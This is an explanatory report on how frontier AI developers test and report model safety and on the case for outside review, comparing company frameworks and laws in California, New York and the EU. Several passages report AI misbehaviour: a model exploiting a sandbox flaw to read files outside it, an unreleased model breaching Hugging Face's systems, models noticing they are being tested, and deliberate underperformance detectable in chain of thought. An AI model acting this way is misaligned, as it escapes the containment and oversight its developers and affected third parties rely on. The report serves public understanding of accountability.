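# Outside accountability for AI developers' safety testing and reporting

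## How AI developers test their models and report the results

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for danger before releasing them. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur produce a pathogen, or a dangerous tendency, such as hiding its actions from the people supervising it. The company usually chooses these tests, runs most of them and interprets the scores. It then publishes results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

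The system card builds on the developer's safety framework, a set of written rules on which risks the developer tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk at which the developer has promised to take further measures, such as restricting access or tightening security. Some thresholds include a number, but many are descriptions in words, and someone has to decide whether a model fits them.

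### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes most of the process in more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is the general release, with filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser filters.

Developers first choose which version of a model to test. Training produces a series of snapshots, saved at different stages. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can learn little about what a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Anthropic ran some biology tests on the final snapshot and others on an earlier helpful-only version, and it reported which one it used for each test. The public has no access to the earlier snapshots or the helpful-only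 version, so it can't check how closely they resemble the model on sale.

Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, though outside firms helped build several of them. For biology, it combined automated tests with expert red teaming, in which specialists try to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and then grade that help. Anthropic's process gives it some choice over which tests to run. For models that do not push the frontier, it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. It also plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that slips past the screening of gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the design is biologically viable. Outsiders see the tests that Anthropic reports, but only Anthropic knows which others it considered and dropped.

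A score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out the model's abilities. Strictly, it shows only that the model did at least this well under the test's conditions. In one test, which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped to run, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how unseen sequences will perform and designs better ones. Anthropic allowed two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each of eight attempts. In a second version, it allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The card gives both sets of limits, but readers cannot work out how much more a determined team could have got from the model. Anthropic describes drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness as "challenging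 and error-prone", even for experienced researchers.

Models have also become better at noticing tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new versions on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

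### Comparing scores with thresholds

This step mostly requires judgment. Anthropic's framework distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind.

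For CB-1, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse on the DNA-screening test, where it met all five criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards, as it had for earlier models.

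By contrast, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, although the model also passed marks that Anthropic had set there. On the RNA task, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants from the top of the US labor market. Anthropic regards such results as early indicators that cannot settle the question alone. It relied instead on red teamers, who reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, offered over-optimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. That decision may well be right. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi, who reviews these cards at length, asked what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold in the November card, and that question applies to the September card too.

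A score inside the danger range does not necessarily settle whether a model has reached a danger threshold. When Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the result fell in the range it associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer separated strong models from stronger ones and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic could have raised them before it ran the test.

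Judgment matters most in assessing whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic assesses the second criterion by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. For Mythos 5.1, the most significant evidence came from Anthropic's staff, who had used the model daily and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic also consulted internal measures of acceleration, many of which it has redacted from its public documents.

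The margin was thinner for Mythos 5.2. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that nobody can confidently place that below 2. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold. The day after release, according to thezvi, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, to disclose that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects, but someone who read only the system card would have wrongly concluded that the company had not met the threshold.

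The developer can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment covering all its models, includes updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons among its policy changes.

### Who decides, and what the public gets

Outside testers contribute evidence for decisions that the company makes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release. It worked mainly from material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. In its statement, which Anthropic printed in the card, METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold.

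OpenAI works with outside assessors on similar terms. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which never depends on the result.

A developer can apply its own rules against its short-term interest. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached a cybersecurity threshold it calls Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI then planned to give a group of testers first access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree with the finding, and if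 the company had reached the opposite one, outsiders would have had little evidence to dispute it.

Developers publish most of this in the system card, including unflattering findings. Anthropic disclosed that during outside testing Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. In a risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had redacted text that could help people misuse the model, or that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify release. An internal team saw the full version. METR, which has seen some of Anthropic's non-public evidence, wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

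Readers cannot always interpret a published figure. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview included a survey in which technical staff estimated that their productivity gain was about fourfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, could not establish in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what "productivity" meant in the survey or how far Anthropic endorsed the number. Cards also change after release. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and put the new results in an appendix.

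### Why it matters who runs the tests

A developer earns money when it releases a model and loses ground to competitors when it waits, and it also produces the evidence on whether release is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to companies "checking their own homework". The evidence may still be accurate, but readers have reason to want more than the developer's word, and the published record often doesn't provide it. According to the paper, public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

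A card may report a low score for helping with bioweapons because the model lacks the ability, or because the testers used a weak copy of it, gave it too little time or wrote poor prompts. Readers may be unable to tell which from the card. A careful developer that reports its own shortcomings may also look worse than one that never looked for any. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes and conceded that this standard of rigor would be inadequate for more capable models.

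### Four faults

Outside pressure might correct four different faults, which call for different remedies.

A developer may skip a test entirely. Anthropic did not run its automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1, though it had used them on earlier models, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores. This is a mild case, since Anthropic was open about the decision and had a fair argument for it. But outsiders could no longer compare the new model's scores with those of earlier models, in an area where Anthropic itself had become less confident.

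A developer may also run a test badly. The red teamers who probed Mythos 5.1 for weapons risks generally used an earlier helpful-only copy, and Anthropic suspects that this copy's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because of those weaknesses. It reported that the problem modestly reduced its confidence and that it was working on a fix.

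Developers can also leave test results out of their reports, which researchers call selective reporting. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi found that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) switched between two older models for comparison so that the new model always did better, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. Only Google knows whether the missing comparisons were unfavorable or just uninteresting.

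A developer may also draw a conclusion that its results do not support. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

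An expert can catch a bad inference if a report includes the evidence, but finding withheld results takes access to non-public evidence or a prior record of what the developer meant to test. Much of the disagreement over outside oversight is about how far to go in providing such evidence, access and records, and there are four broad positions. Supporters of developer self-governance would leave testing and reporting to developers, because companies know their own models best and have reputations to protect. Supporters of mandatory publication want the law to make developers disclose their frameworks and results so that anyone can criticize them. Supporters of mandatory outside review want independent experts with access to non-public evidence to check the developer's work. Supporters of approval before release would bar a developer from selling a model until a government body had reviewed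 the required tests and approved the sale, as with new drugs.

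## The case for leaving testing and reporting to the developers

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), US President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Developers also defend this arrangement, though not always as a permanent one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. So part of the disagreement is about whether developers should lead while the science of testing is still immature.

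### Why developers might do it best

Developers have the models, the computing power and the people who trained the models, which matters most for expensive tests. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the main worry was that someone would retrain it to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI tested this by doing the retraining itself. It said few organizations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This is a good argument for having developers run such tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone what to publish.

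Testing methods also change faster than rules. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its own board to approve them. A legislature would be even slower. Anthropic has also had to rewrite its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, as people found ambiguities in it. In July, for example, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

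The drawback is that a company can change a threshold as it gets close to crossing it. The July wording took effect a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of the risk report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, against a threshold of two, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed". Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so any benefit to the company from the new wording was brief.

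A third argument is that good practice spreads without being required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure.

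There is some evidence that leading by example works. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi goes through Anthropic's review of its own policy and counts among the successes that it got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and that California and New York then wrote the idea into law. But those laws compel developers to act. Amodei, the main advocate of leading by example, now proposes federal legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, so even he does not think example is enough.

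Finally, a company that causes harm may lose customers, pay higher insurance premiums or face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to test carefully whether or not a regulator demands it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since cut off its training of frontier models from the live internet and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

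That was a substantial response, but it came after an incident with an identifiable victim. Liability works less well against the disasters that safety frameworks address. No company could pay for the damage a pandemic causes, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make a developer take the full cost into account, and insurers can't easily price an event that has never happened.

General law can also lead developers to disclose information. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened. It also disclosed in the prospectus that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Supporters of self-governance can fairly say that existing law on share sales worked here.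 But that law protects investors, and it applied because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the frameworks require

The three main frameworks have a common outline. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which all three companies belong, describes two stages, both carried out by internal teams. The teams first test a model against the thresholds. If it crosses one, they test the safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

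The table compares Anthropic's version of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Ability to help make known or novel chemical and biological weapons; heavy reliance on AI that could carry out sabotage; automated research | A "High" or "Critical" rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement; Critical also requires safeguards during development | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control, with earlier tests meant to give warning |
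| Who decides, and who can allow an exception | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Internal governance councils |
| How the rules change | The same two officers propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust; Anthropic publishes each version by its effective date, with a change log | The advisory group reviews changes and leadership decides | The company revises the framework as its understanding develops |

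None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to release a model. The nearest thing is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. In most cases, though, the trustees learn of the decision after the two officers have made it.

Anthropic relies more on its own employees as a check. It promises to show the unredacted risk report to at least 200 of them, to accept anonymous reports that it has broken the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It also promises that about once a year an outside reviewer will check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

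All three frameworks also make some commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them. Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It does promise to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and to match its competitors' precautions if all those with comparable models have strong ones.

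Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but it also weakens the case for self-governance. If each company is free to relax its standards when a rival does, and decides for itself whether a rival has, the standard for all of them can sink toward that of the least careful. A common rule would solve this problem where individual promises can't, which is presumably why Anthropic's recommendations end in outside governance.

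### How the rules have changed

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for what counts as reducing a risk sufficiently. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were split on the changes.

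OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category, arguing that its risks did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion may well need a response from society, but that this does not excuse the developer. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation five months later. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

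Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and divided its AI research threshold into two levels, but it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it was preparing for more dangerous models, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the danger at that level came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) than through theft. That may be right, but Anthropic first activated the standard eight days after weakening it.

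The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment had last appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

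In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that it grades itself on. It said these goals were "not hard commitments".

Outside reactions were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argued that honesty about constraints was better than promises a company would not keep. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but held that it had broken promises people had relied on, which would make future promises from any lab harder to trust. These judgments are compatible. A company that warns people before it abandons a promise does less damage than one that quietly breaks it, but a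 promise of this kind is valuable mainly because it holds when keeping it becomes difficult.

Later versions tightened some of Anthropic's procedures. In April, the company let the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose that it had made redactions, which it was already doing. The July version also loosened two rules. Anthropic no longer had to show the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, and the information in a report could be up to 30 days old at publication. Since February, Anthropic has promised to explain more about its decisions, but it has not restored its promise to stop.

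OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records OpenAI's reply that the team remains. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before release, which is stricter than checking a model only before it goes on sale.

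### Outside testing by invitation

Self-governance does not exclude outsiders, but the developer chooses them and sets the terms. Frontier Model Forum gives such assessments three purposes:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, review whether those tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe.
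- **Robustness** means testing the developer's claims by different methods, which the assessors choose. This includes trying to break through a model's safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a specialized biology test.

Only assessments for confirmation or robustness check the developer, because an assessor who supplements the developer's work has effectively joined its testing team. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them. It also notes that few organizations can do this work, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

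OpenAI says it gives its assessors models intended for the public by default. For GPT-5, by its account, it gave them early versions of the model, selected results from its own tests and, where needed, an assurance that it would not retain their data. Testers in biology and cybersecurity could use versions both with and without safeguards. Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

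In return, assessors accept limits on what they can publish. OpenAI says that it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it has released are broader than that. One defines confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and the assessor's own work based on them. It requires written approval before publication and doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work on the public version of a model without approval. Most confidentiality duties under it end after two years, long after the decision to release the model. OpenAI has approved detailed reports by several assessors, including METR, so the review doesn't block everything. But the public can't know what an assessor left out or never submitted.

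Anthropic gave METR deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

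Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. The argument is plausible and would partly apply under mandatory review too. But under self-governance, the company that benefits from secrecy also decides whether it is justified.

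Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, its policy requires one only when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated research threshold. The company based its November announcement on what it expected from future models, so a review may still depend on the trust requesting one.

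### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

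A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero in the study, and there are sensible reasons not to describe security in detail. The study therefore measures whether outsiders could tell that companies had kept their promises, not whether they had kept them. But damage to a company's reputation is the only penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, and the public can't impose it without seeing whether the company kept its word.

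The wording of the promises also leaves room for dispute. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, but it published the model card, a short version of a system card, several weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Campaigners have also accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The promise to publish worked fairly well. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found 12 published frameworks, and most of those companies had not had one before.

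Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. AI developers could reasonably object that mature industries set too high a standard for a field this young, but that objection is weaker against the 52%, because at least one AI company already used each practice counted in that score.

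The Seoul promise to stop has held up less well. It made no exception for what competitors do, and the current Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, which include one, are hard to reconcile with it. Neither company is known to have released a model under such an exception, so we don't yet know how they would use it.

Companies also report on their own compliance. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed four shortcomings. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that were not designed to show the required safety margin. It judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such information, and the disclosure is good evidence that self-reporting can be honest. But Anthropic then extended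 the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. It had reasons for both changes, including that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work, but it did not have to convince anyone outside the company.

One goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap was to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific, public and difficult, but Anthropic graded the result itself.

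## The case for requiring developers to publish

A company that writes its own safety rules and judges its own compliance can also drop the rules. Supporters of mandatory publication would let companies keep writing the rules but legally require them to publish the rules, follow them and report on each new model. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a related system, under which companies disclose more to regulators but less to the public.

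### "Trust but verify"

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the argument at length in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose a first law designed largely to produce evidence.

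Under such a law, companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise. In return, they must disclose what they do and the evidence behind it, and government bodies get some power to check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write later rules.

This approach first appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

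SB 53 prescribes no particular tests, so legislators don't have to rewrite it whenever tests go out of date. It also adds little burden for careful developers. Anthropic's system cards, for example, already go well beyond what the law requires. The law matters more for companies that publish less, or that might be tempted to publish less in future.

Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up outside evaluation, get better information on serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Their report discloses that some contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential reports.

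### What California requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

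SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An influence campaign that swung an election would usually fall outside this definition, so the law is unlikely to penalize a developer that stops testing for persuasion, as OpenAI did.

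A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests thresholds, what safeguards follow, how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, makes sure staff follow the framework, and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must also explain how it draws on existing standards and when it will revise the framework.

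SB 53 requires developers to describe each approach but rarely specifies what the approach should be. For example, a developer must explain how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any. It must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. A system card that contains all the required information is enough to comply.

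SB 53 would probably have prohibited Google from publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, even though Google called the model's release experimental. The law requires a covered developer to publish on time unless it gives outsiders the model primarily so that they can help develop or evaluate it. That exception would be hard to apply to a product open to the general public.

SB 53 does less to address selective reporting. A developer must summarize the assessments it made under its framework, so outsiders can notice a missing result if the framework names the test. They can't if the framework requires only suitable tests, which is a drawback of leaving tests unspecified, as Anthropic does. A summary may also leave out the details an expert would need to find a bad inference.

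A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. There is a good case for this secrecy, since the summaries could reveal weaknesses in a company's security. But it also means the public learns least about automated AI research, where much of the danger could arise before any release.

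Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years, which lets investigators ask for it later. But nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction first, and "trade secrets" could cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's study of its research pace.

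A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. Neither rule covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The rules would therefore often not apply to a developer that draws an honest but mistaken conclusion from weak evidence, though they might apply to one that hid a result it knew to be alarming.

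A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue over these breaches, although the law separately protects whistleblowers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

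A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The state could allege several violations at once, but a company that expected to gain a lot from an early release would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53 and ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law requires safety plans and transparency reports but omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts. It also sets lower fines than the original proposal and requires developers to help pay for oversight. Morrison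 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments define a large frontier developer by revenue, as California does, instead of by computing power.

New York's and California's laws differ mainly in who can fill in the details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's financial regulator has broad powers to make rules as well as enforce them. If companies publish frameworks that are too vague, the regulator may be able to require more detail without waiting for a new statute. In California, a state department will recommend updates to the law's main definitions each year, but the legislature must act for them to take effect.

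The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Its threshold is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's, and regulators can add models trained with less computation case by case, as Third Way, a US think tank, notes. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act says little about how to do this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers safety and security. Marta Ziosi, who worked on the Carnegie report, helped lead one of the drafting groups. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says regulators will assume that a company following the code is complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way.

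Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a Safety and Security Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP, the report describes how the company identified, analyzed and reduced systemic risks. But the company has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries.

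| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that regulators designate |
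| What the public gets | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each release | The framework and transparency reports | Summaries, in some cases |
| Examples of what goes to government | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Incident reports | The framework and full model report; incident reports |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Financial regulator and Attorney General; lower fines than first proposed | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

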